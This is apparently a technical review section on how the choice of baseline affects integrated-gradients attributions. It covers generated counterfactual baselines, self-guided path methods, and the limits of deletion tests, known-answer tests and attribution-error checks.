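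The choice of baseline matters most when the sign of disease is something missing. Doctors diagnose swallowing disorders from maps of the pressure in the oesophagus, where weak or absent pressure can be the symptom. An all-zero baseline matches that symptom, so the method gives it little or no attribution. A healthy version of the same map has normal pressure in that area, so the symptom can show up as a difference.

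Real counterfactuals are never perfect. Geiger and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error, similar to the earlier bound for two nearby baselines. The worst-case error shrinks in proportion to the distance between the baseline and the perfect counterfactual, but a more distant baseline may do better in a particular case.

A medically perfect baseline can also hide a fault in the model. Suppose a classifier has learned to identify collapsed lungs by detecting the tubes that doctors use to treat them. A baseline that restores the lung but keeps the tube gives the tube no attribution. To expose the fault, the baseline has to change whatever the classifier relies on, even if a doctor would consider it irrelevant.

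### GANMEX

*GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) generates baselines to explain why a classifier chose one class rather than another. Apples and oranges are both round, so an explanation of "why an apple and not an orange?" should highlight colour. A black baseline may not give such an explanation, even if it is used to explain the difference between the two classes' scores. The score for "orange" may stay near zero all the way from the black image to the apple, and the attributions would then hardly depend on which alternative the user named.

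Their ideal baseline is the image x̃ that minimises

‖x − x̃‖ − log R(x̃) − log S(x̃)

R is the probability that the image is realistic, and S is the classifier's probability for the target class. The first term keeps the baseline close to the input being explained. The search could return an adversarial image without R, or the input itself without S.

R has no simple formula, so the researchers train a generative adversarial network. One network generates images while another learns to tell them from real ones, which pushes the first to make them more realistic. They adapted StarGAN, a network that converts images from one class to another, and made two main changes:

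- StarGAN normally trains its own class recogniser. GANMEX replaces it with the classifier that the user wants to explain and keeps that classifier fixed.
- GANMEX adds a penalty for changing pixels. StarGAN only requires that converting an image back recovers the original, so it could turn a red 3 into a green 8 and then back into a red 3.

To test the first change, Shih and colleagues replaced the classifier's trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time. When the baselines came from a generator that had trained its own class recogniser, they and the attribution maps stayed much the same, so they revealed little about the classifier. Both changed with GANMEX, which shows that its baseline depends on the classifier but doesn't show that the resulting map is correct.

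A second test used pictures of objects pasted onto background scenes, with each combination of object and scene as its own class. If two classes share a scene, the attribution should fall on the object, and if they share an object, it should fall on the scene. The score is the average attribution per pixel in the shared area divided by the average in the area that differs, so lower is better.

| Baseline | Different objects | Different scenes | Overall |
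|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.711 | 2.440 | 1.591 |
| Nearest training image from the target class | 0.850 | 1.254 | 0.852 |
| Expected Gradients over the target class | 0.610 | 1.074 | 0.846 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 | 0.747 |

GANMEX did best in every column, and the table compares it directly with the nearest real example. However, its score of 1.027 for different scenes means the shared object still got slightly more attribution per pixel than the scene that distinguished the classes.

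### Counterfactual baselines for medical images

Geiger and colleagues generated healthy versions of medical images in two ways. The first uses a variational autoencoder, which represents each image as a short list of numbers. They adjusted the diseased image's list until the classifier gave the image reconstructed from it a 0.99 probability of being healthy, with a limit of 50 steps.

The second uses a diffusion model, which learns to make images by removing noise. The researchers added noise to the diseased image, then removed it while steering the model towards the label "healthy". This procedure does not use the classifier, so it has the same weakness as the stand-alone generator in the GANMEX test. The classifier may not classify the result as healthy, and the baseline may keep something that the classifier wrongly relies on.

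The baselines were tested on 80 swallowing pressure maps, 263 chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung and 277 brain scans showing a tumour. Each image came with an outline of the diseased area. The table gives the share of attribution that fell outside that outline, so lower is better.

| Baseline | Pressure maps | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Mean of all normal images | 81% | 91% | 83% |
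| One random normal image | 83% | 94% | 75% |
| Expected Gradients with 50 normal images | 82% | 92% | 74% |
| Counterfactual from the autoencoder | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Counterfactual from the diffusion model | 75% | 85% | 60% |

Both counterfactuals beat all three baselines made from normal images on every dataset. A second score, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the attributions rank pixels inside the outline above those outside, and higher is better. The autoencoder's counterfactuals scored 0.32, 0.13 and 0.45 on the three datasets, compared with 0.24, 0.12 and 0.37 for Expected Gradients with normal images. The diffusion model's counterfactuals scored 0.23 on the pressure maps, so they had no advantage there.

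The gains over simple baselines were sometimes small. With a blurred copy as the baseline, 87 per cent of the attribution on chest X-rays fell outside the outline, slightly better than with the autoencoder. On brain scans, an all-zero baseline did better than any of the normal-image baselines and only slightly worse than the counterfactuals, probably because the tumours are mostly bright, so a black baseline doesn't hide them. Even with the best baseline, at least 60 per cent of the attribution fell outside the outline on every dataset.

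The study did not test the nearest normal image, which is a stronger baseline than a random one. It therefore shows that tailoring the baseline to the input helps, but not that a generated image is better than a well-chosen real one.

Scoring attributions by the outline also assumes that the classifier uses only the diseased area. Geiger and colleagues made a map with no attribution outside the outline and ran deletion tests on it. If the assumption were right, deleting the pixels inside the outline should have lowered the classifier's confidence especially quickly, but it did not consistently do that. The classifier may have used information elsewhere in the image, or the replacement pixels may have confused it. The researchers could not tell which, so they did not use deletion tests to judge the baselines.

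They also added artificial tumours to healthy brain scans, so that the original scan was the perfect counterfactual for each image. Using the original scans as baselines gave the best attributions. The scores worsened gradually as they moved the baseline from the original scan through the generated versions to zeros, which supports the idea that a closer approximation to the perfect counterfactual gives a better explanation.

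### Explaining uncertainty

To show why a model is unsure, *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) explains the entropy of a prediction instead of the score for one class. The baseline is a similar image that the model assigns to the same class with near certainty. For an untidy 4 that the model partly confuses with a 9, it would be a tidier 4. Unlike Tan's maximum entropy baseline, this one has entropy close to zero, so the attributions add up to nearly all of the input's uncertainty.

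To find the baseline, they search the compressed lists of a variational autoencoder for the list z that minimises

d(ψ(z), x) + (1/2m) · Σⱼ zⱼ²

while requiring the model to be almost certain of the class it originally predicted. Here ψ(z) is the image reconstructed from z, d measures its difference from the explained input, and m is the length of the list. The second term keeps z close to the lists that the autoencoder normally produces.

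The path starts as a straight line between two lists of numbers, which the autoencoder decodes into the baseline and a reconstruction of the explained input. It also decodes every point between them into an image, so the intermediate images look like digits or faces instead of two overlaid images. The reconstruction is never exact, so the path ends with a short straight line from the reconstruction to the real input.

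Perez and colleagues then blurred the pixels that contributed most to the uncertainty and measured how much the uncertainty fell. The table shows the reduction after blurring 1 per cent of the information in a digit or 5 per cent in a photograph of a face.

| Baseline and path | Digits | Smiles | Arched eyebrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline, straight path | 47% | 8% | 10% |
| Black and white baselines, straight paths | 38% | 15% | 21% |
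| Generated baseline, straight path | 75% | 18% | 21% |
| Generated baseline, generated path | 75% | 32% | 24% |

On digits, the whole gain comes from the generated baseline. On smiles, most of it comes from the path. On eyebrows, a generated baseline with a straight path does no better than using both black and white baselines, which don't need a generator.

### Methods that find their own end point

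Some methods alter the input without using a generator. *IG2* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) takes a reference image from another class and repeatedly changes the input being explained to bring the network's internal activations closer to those for the reference. The final altered image is the baseline, and the path follows the changes that led to it.

Zhuo and Ge argue that this baseline is realistic, but their search uses the same optimisation as an adversarial attack, and nothing in it requires a realistic image. The test results conflict. In Zhuo and Ge's ImageNet test, the method's attributions matched the marked objects better than those from Expected Gradients, scoring 0.805 against 0.666. When Geiger and colleagues tried the method on medical images, it put 88 to 96 per cent of the attribution outside the outlines, more than a baseline of zeros did on all three datasets.

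SIGMA, which Henry, Ruget and colleagues, in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, describe as free of baselines, needs no reference image either. It follows the model's falling confidence away from the input:

1. Add a small random pattern to the image, then subtract the same pattern from the original image, and compare the model's confidence in the two results.
2. Use the difference to estimate which way confidence falls, and move the image a step in that direction.
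3. Compute the gradient for every pixel and scale the gradients so that they add up to the drop in confidence at this step.
4. Repeat until confidence in the original class falls below 1 per cent, then add up the scaled gradients.

If xₖ is the image after k steps and gₖᵢ is the gradient for pixel i at that point, the attribution is

Σₖ gₖᵢ · [f(xₖ₋₁) − f(xₖ)] / Σⱼ gₖⱼ

The attributions add up to f(x) minus the confidence at the end point, so the end point acts as a baseline. The random patterns, the step size and the 1 per cent limit determine it, rather than the user. In one example, different runs turned a photograph of a goldfish into images that the network labelled as a loggerhead turtle, a tiger shark or a hammerhead. FRInGe, from Martino and Tschiatschek, likewise finds its own end point.

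In one respect, SIGMA depends less on its end point than integrated gradients does. Its formula has no factor for how far a pixel has moved, so a pixel doesn't get zero attribution just because its colour matches the end point. Without that factor, however, the formula is not a true path integral, and completeness holds only because the third step rescales the attributions to sum to the change in confidence. This rescaling can distort the attributions when positive and negative gradients nearly cancel. For example, if two pixels have gradients of 0.51 and −0.49, the sum is 0.02. Matching a drop in confidence of 0.1 then multiplies both gradients by 5, which gives attributions of 2.55 and −2.45.

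A bigger problem is that the final image still looks like a noisy goldfish to a person. The attributions are therefore based on comparing a goldfish that the network recognises with one that it does not, and may reveal more about how to fool the network than about how it normally recognises goldfish. Henry and colleagues also added these images to the training data, which made a network more resistant to noise and attacks.

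SIGMA's scores were mixed. SIGMA narrowly beat three other path methods on three image classifiers when the test restored pixels in order of attribution, but on a fourth it scored 0.75, while integrated gradients with a black baseline scored 0.76. On scans of lung nodules, SIGMA's strongest attribution fell inside the marked area 58 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for integrated gradients. On X-rays of baggage, it did so 58 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for integrated gradients. SIGMA also averaged over seven paths per image, which would smooth its attribution maps.

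### What a generator adds to the explanation

A generator makes adversarial baselines less likely by limiting the search to images it can produce. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) distinguishes a small meaningful change, such as adding feathers to turn a fish into a bird, from a noisy one. But a realistic image can still differ from the input in ways that have nothing to do with the prediction, and these differences can receive attribution too.

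Such errors can be large, as they were for chest X-rays. About 97 per cent of the pixel differences between an X-ray and its generated healthy version lay outside the diseased area. Integrated gradients reduced this to 88 per cent for the autoencoder, because it gives little weight to changes that barely affect the score. Geiger and colleagues also measured how far the generated images were from real healthy ones in the classifier's internal activations. For chest X-rays, the distance fell only from 414 for the diseased images to 388 for the autoencoder's healthy versions. For brain scans, it fell from 1,240 to 291.

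The computing time is modest by comparison. On one graphics processor, the autoencoders took about 30 to 65 minutes to train and the diffusion models 11 to 41 hours. Once trained, they generated each baseline in at most a few seconds. Getting enough data may be harder. Shih and colleagues found that the limits of their method depended on the number of classes, the number of images in each class and the difficulty of the task.

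Generated baselines also make explanations harder to compare. One patient's baseline may have a smaller tumour and another's may have none, even if the classifier labels both baselines healthy. In the lending model, one generator might turn an approval into a refusal by lowering income and another by raising debts, and the attributions would go to whichever feature was changed. Sobieski and Biecek partly solve this by finding one direction in a generator's compressed space that changes the classifier's decision across a whole dataset, so every baseline involves a similar kind of change. The distance moved still varies from image to image.

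### When a real example is preferable

For a machine with a few sensors and a long record of normal operation, a real example from that record is usually a better baseline than a generated one. The record will often contain an example close to the anomaly, whereas a generator could produce a combination of readings that the machine can never reach, and a technician might not notice. Real examples are also safer when there is too little data to train a generator, or when someone may later dispute the explanation and ask where the baseline came from.

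Generated baselines are most useful for images such as medical scans, where no two examples line up pixel by pixel, but the benefit depends on how much the images vary. In tests by Tritscher and colleagues, using the nearest normal photograph as the baseline worked fairly well for damaged wire mesh, perhaps because pieces of mesh look much alike.

Users who have both options can compare them for each input. They can check that the model assigns the generated baseline to the intended class, look for changes in places that should have stayed the same, and measure whether the baseline is closer to the input being explained than the nearest real example is. If it isn't closer, the generator has added its own errors without providing a better match.

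## Do better-chosen baselines give better attributions, and how can one tell?

For most networks, nobody knows the correct attributions, so there is nothing to check an explanation against. The correct answer also depends on the baseline, as in the product example. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers use four kinds of indirect test to decide which explanations to trust:

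- Deletion and insertion tests remove or restore features in order of attribution and track the model's score.
- Known-answer tests use a model whose rule the researchers already know.
- Expert labels mark the features that people think should matter.
- Stability checks measure whether attributions change when they should and stay the same when they should not.

### Deletion tests need a baseline too

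A deletion test has to replace each deleted feature with some value, and that value is itself a baseline. For example, the linear model f = 2x₁ + x₂ gives the input (3, 4) a score of 10. With zeros as the baseline, integrated gradients attributes 6 to x₁ and 4 to x₂, which ranks x₁ first. If the training mean is (2, 1), using it as the baseline gives 2 and 3, which ranks x₂ first. The table shows the score after a test deletes the top-ranked feature, where lower is better.

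| Baseline for the attributions | Test replaces with zeros | Test replaces with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 4 | 8 |
| Mean | 6 | 7 |

Attributions computed from a baseline do best on the test that replaces features with that baseline's values. In any linear model, replacing feature i's value xᵢ with the baseline value rᵢ lowers the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. Integrated gradients with baseline r gives feature i exactly this attribution, so no other ranking of the features can do better on that test.

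*Back to the Baseline* proves that integrated gradients ties with three other methods when deleted features are replaced with zeros. It also considers a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted feature. The best ranking in that test starts with the most negative weights, because the noise raises each feature by 0.5 on average, so deleting those features first lowers the score fastest. The paper ranks them in the reverse order, but the best ranking depends only on the weights, so the paper is right that changing the replacement changes which method wins.

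The same thing happens in deep networks. In deletion tests on ResNet50, with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the ranking of the methods changed substantially with the replacement value. Insertion tests gave steadier rankings over 11 replacement values, but this was because of a flaw in the test, which mostly measures how quickly a method produces images that resemble the training data. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images that were unlike the training data, judging by the network's internal activations. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data.

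Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more stable measure. *Back to the Baseline* tested this with 12 methods and 10 replacement values, and the ranking of the methods still depended on which value was used.

The paper's remedy is a replacement image made for each network. An optimiser adjusts the image until the activations in the second-to-last layer are as close to zero as possible, so almost no information reaches the final layer. To keep the image fairly natural, the optimiser holds the strength of each spatial frequency at its average for the dataset and changes only the phase, which determines where edges and patterns appear. For a given departure from the training data, this image removed more information than the usual replacements did.

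The image does not depend on the photograph under test, which avoids a problem with realistic fillings. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A generative model would probably replace deleted snow with more snow, so the score would hardly change even if the attributions were correct.

The remedy makes deletion tests more reasonable but not neutral. The new image is still a baseline, and the linear example suggests that a test using it would favour attributions measured from the same image. The evidence also concerns only how much information the image removes and how unfamiliar it is to the network, not whether the resulting rankings are correct. Repeating a deletion test with several replacement values is safer. For example, the low DiffID scores of black baselines would be more convincing if they stayed low with replacements that resemble none of the baselines.

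### Searching for the baseline with the best score

If the score depends on the baseline, one can also search for the baseline that scores best. Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *BEE*, do this for image classifiers:

1. Choose a metric, such as the deletion score.
2. Use 5,000 training images to learn which type of baseline tends to score well for which images. The five types are constant values, blur, uniform noise, Gaussian noise centred on the input, and training images.
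3. For each new image, draw eight baselines, favouring the promising types, and compute an attribution map from each.
4. Score all eight maps on the metric and keep the best.

A fine-tuned version of BEE updates what it has learned after every draw. BEE normally works on activations in the network's last convolutional layer instead of pixels, so its baselines are activations too. It also multiplies each gradient by the activation at that point on the path, so the attributions no longer satisfy completeness.

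The table gives results for ResNet101 on ImageNet. The last column is the average drop in the network's confidence when its input contains only the parts of the image that the map highlights.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Drop in confidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 13.49 | 39.87 | 37.5% |
| The same, with baseline search | 13.01 | 42.13 | 21.4% |
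| Integrated gradients on activations, no search | 13.72 | 47.53 | 17.2% |
| BEE, fine-tuned | 10.42 | 51.73 | 11.1% |

BEE lowered the deletion score by 23 per cent, but searching for a better pixel baseline lowered it by only 4 per cent. On the insertion and confidence-drop metrics, moving from pixels to activations helped more than the search did. Much of BEE's improvement therefore comes from changes other than the choice of pixel baseline.

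The comparison also favours BEE because BEE keeps the best of eight maps, chosen by the same metric used in the comparison, while each rival method produces only one map. This selection would improve BEE's score even if the maps differed only by chance. If their scores followed a bell curve, the best of eight would be about 1.4 standard deviations better than a typical map, and the best of 64 about 2.3. BEE's deletion score kept improving with more draws, from 10.42 with eight to 8.01 with 64.

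Barkan and colleagues run the search separately for each metric, so the three scores in the last row can come from three different maps of the same photograph. Uniform noise most often produced the best map for deletion (51 per cent of the time), while noise centred on the input most often did so for insertion (41 per cent). The researchers acknowledge that users often want one explanation that does well on several metrics, which BEE does not yet provide.

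The trends were reportedly similar when the tests replaced pixels with values other than black. This eases the concern about using black, but selecting and judging maps with the same metric still gives them an advantage. A better test would select the map with one metric and judge it with another that replaces pixels differently. The experiment shows that the baseline strongly affects these scores, but not whether the best-scoring map describes the network more accurately.

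### Networks with known rules

One way to avoid replacement values is to build a network whose correct explanation is known. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 networks by hand so that each one detects a particular group of atoms in a molecule. They tested each network on molecules with the group and on more than 5 million without it, and found no errors. If an explanation ranks an atom outside the group above one inside it, the error must be in the explanation.

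They ran integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. An atom whose features are all zero can neither send nor receive signals in these networks, so the network behaves as if the atom were absent.

Even so, the results depended on how the network combined its atoms into a final answer. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 networks in the version that uses a smooth form of "or", but for only one in the version that takes the maximum over the atoms. Both versions classify real molecules correctly, but they respond differently to the partly scaled molecules along the path.

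For one of the three remaining networks in the better version, the ranking was imperfect in about 15 per cent of molecules, and the researchers traced the cause. The network contains a unit that detects a nitrogen atom bonded to at least four carbons. At position α on the path, the features of every atom and bond are multiplied by α. Each carbon's signal is the product of three such values, so it equals α³, and for a nitrogen with four carbons the unit's output is

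ReLU(4α³ − 3)

This is 1 for the real molecule but 0 until α reaches about 0.91. Beyond that point, a slight change in any of the four carbons changes the output, so a carbon outside the target group can receive attribution. In one molecule, the network gave the right answer with or without such a carbon, yet the carbon received more attribution than two atoms in the group. Most of its attribution came from points on the path where the atoms were 96 to 98 per cent present, which is impossible in a real molecule.

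WOMBAT therefore shows that an explanation can be wrong even with a sensible baseline, because the path can add errors. It cannot show which baseline is best, since the researchers used only one. They warn against treating its results as a ranking, because nobody knows how often the same faults occur in trained networks. The test checks only the order of the atoms and ignores the signs of the attributions.

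The best evidence that the choice of baseline affects accuracy comes from two earlier known-answer tests that did vary it, Geiger and colleagues' test on brain scans with artificial tumours and Tan's on artificial tables. But a known-answer test has to assume that one comparison is the right one. That is easy to justify when the researcher has added the tumour. In the product example, a test that used the attributions from (0, 0) as the known answer would count those from (1, 0) as wrong, even though they are correct for a different comparison.

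### Expert labels and stability checks

Comparing attributions with expert labels requires no replacement values, but it tests the network and the explanation together. Cui and Fan object that this comparison assumes the network has learned its task well and relies on the same signs as people. For example, a correct explanation of the lung classifier that relied on chest tubes would get a low score. Sipple and Youssef's comparison with technicians' judgements depends on the same assumption.

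Stability checks are less demanding. In *Assessing the Reliability of Integrated Gradients-Based Saliency Maps for 3D Point Cloud*, Ciprián-Sánchez, Burmeister and colleagues (2024) studied a network that labels each point in a 3D scan of Paris streets as, for example, a building, vegetation or a road marking. In one test they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and in another they trained it on shuffled labels. The attributions changed in both tests, as they should. As with the similar test of GANMEX, passing shows only that the attributions depend on the network, so a poor baseline can pass too.

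The researchers also ran deletion tests with three baselines and got different results with each. Ranking points by the absolute size of their attributions matched the network's behaviour better than ranking them by signed value. They concluded that integrated gradients found the influential points but did not reliably show whether each one raised or lowered the score. But they used only seven steps along each path, so errors in approximating the integral may partly explain these results.

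Changing the baseline changes what the input is compared with, so unstable attributions are more worrying when two baselines are meant to represent the same thing, such as two random draws from the same normal data.

### Attribution error

Cui and Fan argue that these tests are too crude and propose a measure they call attribution error, the gap between the total of the attributions and the difference in output that they should explain:

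error = |Σᵢ aᵢ − (f(x) − f(x'))|

Here aᵢ is the attribution of feature i. The measure needs no labels or replacement values and works for any baseline. Cui and Fan reject the advice to choose a baseline with a near-zero score, partly because it does not suit object detectors. A detector given a black image still returns boxes and class scores, and a box coordinate near zero has no special meaning. They let the user choose any baseline input and use the model's output for it as the reference.

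Cui and Fan tested the measure on DETR, an object detector, with 1,194 photographs. When they explained class probabilities using features from the middle of the network, the error was 0.27, even though they used 256 steps and then 2,000 for the worst cases. The error was only 0.03 with features closer to the output, probably because the rest of the network was closer to linear. The existing method ODAM, which multiplies features by their gradients, had an error of 0.98, but Cui and Fan acknowledge that this comparison is not strictly fair because ODAM uses a different baseline.

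Attribution error is another name for the completeness check, so it is good at detecting a badly computed integral. An error of 0.27 in a probability is a clear warning. But a small error is not sufficient reason to trust a method, though Cui and Fan treat it as one. Assigning the whole difference to one randomly chosen pixel would also give an error of zero. Every baseline in the product example would too, so the measure can't be used to choose among them.

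### Background data can hide what a model uses

When attributions are averages over background data, whoever supplies the data can influence the explanation. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, found that a biased choice of background data could reduce the SHAP attribution of a sensitive feature, such as gender, by up to 90 per cent without any change to the model. This applies when a company gives an auditor only a selected part of its data. Auditors would be better protected if they drew the background sample themselves from the full dataset.

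### Questions that attributions cannot answer

A positive attribution can be no better than guessing as a guide to whether increasing the feature would raise the score, although people often read it that way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear in this sense if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, whether they use one baseline or a whole distribution.

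Two models can give a feature the same attribution even though they respond differently to a small change in it. Suppose each model has one feature, the baseline is 0, and the explained input is 2. Model A's score rises by 0.5 per unit throughout. Model B's score rises by 1 per unit until the feature reaches 1.5, then falls by 1 per unit. Both models score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the explained input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases. But a small increase in the feature from 2 raises model A's score and lowers model B's, and a user cannot learn from the attribution which will happen.

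The theorem has two main conditions:

- The baseline, or at least part of the baseline distribution, must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. In the example, the user asks about values near 2 and the baseline is 0.
- The model must come from a class rich enough to contain many functions made of straight pieces, like model B. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

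The theorem does not apply if the user knows that the model is linear. For very small changes, the plain gradient at the explained input gives the right answer, which is 0.5 for model A and −1 for model B. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again, as many times as necessary. Choosing a different baseline outside the range of interest would not help, because another pair of models would cause the same problem.

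This is a worst-case result, and it covers models that training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer that objection by reporting that these methods can also fail on average, both for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. Another objection is that attributions divide up a difference between two outputs and were never meant to predict the effect of a change. That is a fair defence, but people do use attributions to make such predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival.

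The theorem also concerns only what users can infer from methods that are complete and linear, so it does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. Sarpong and Commey overstate it when they cite it as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

### What to disclose about a baseline

Since no test can certify a baseline, readers need enough information to judge the comparison. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The checklist centers on five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference input, the path, the distribution of any random changes to the input, and the rule for passing credit back through the network's layers. The reference input and the path matter most for integrated gradients.

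Applied to baselines, and combined with the problems described above, this suggests that a study should state:

- the exact baseline or the rule for choosing it, including any rescaling of the features, and the question that the comparison answers;
- the model's score at the explained input and at the baseline, the total of the attributions, the path and the number of steps;
- for a baseline set, where the data came from, who selected it, how many baselines it contains, any confidence threshold, and the method of sampling, clustering or weighting;
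- how much the attributions change with a fresh draw from the same data, and with another baseline that a reader might reasonably prefer;
- how many baselines the researchers tried, and which score they used if they kept only the best;
- the replacement value in any deletion or insertion test, with results for at least one other value.
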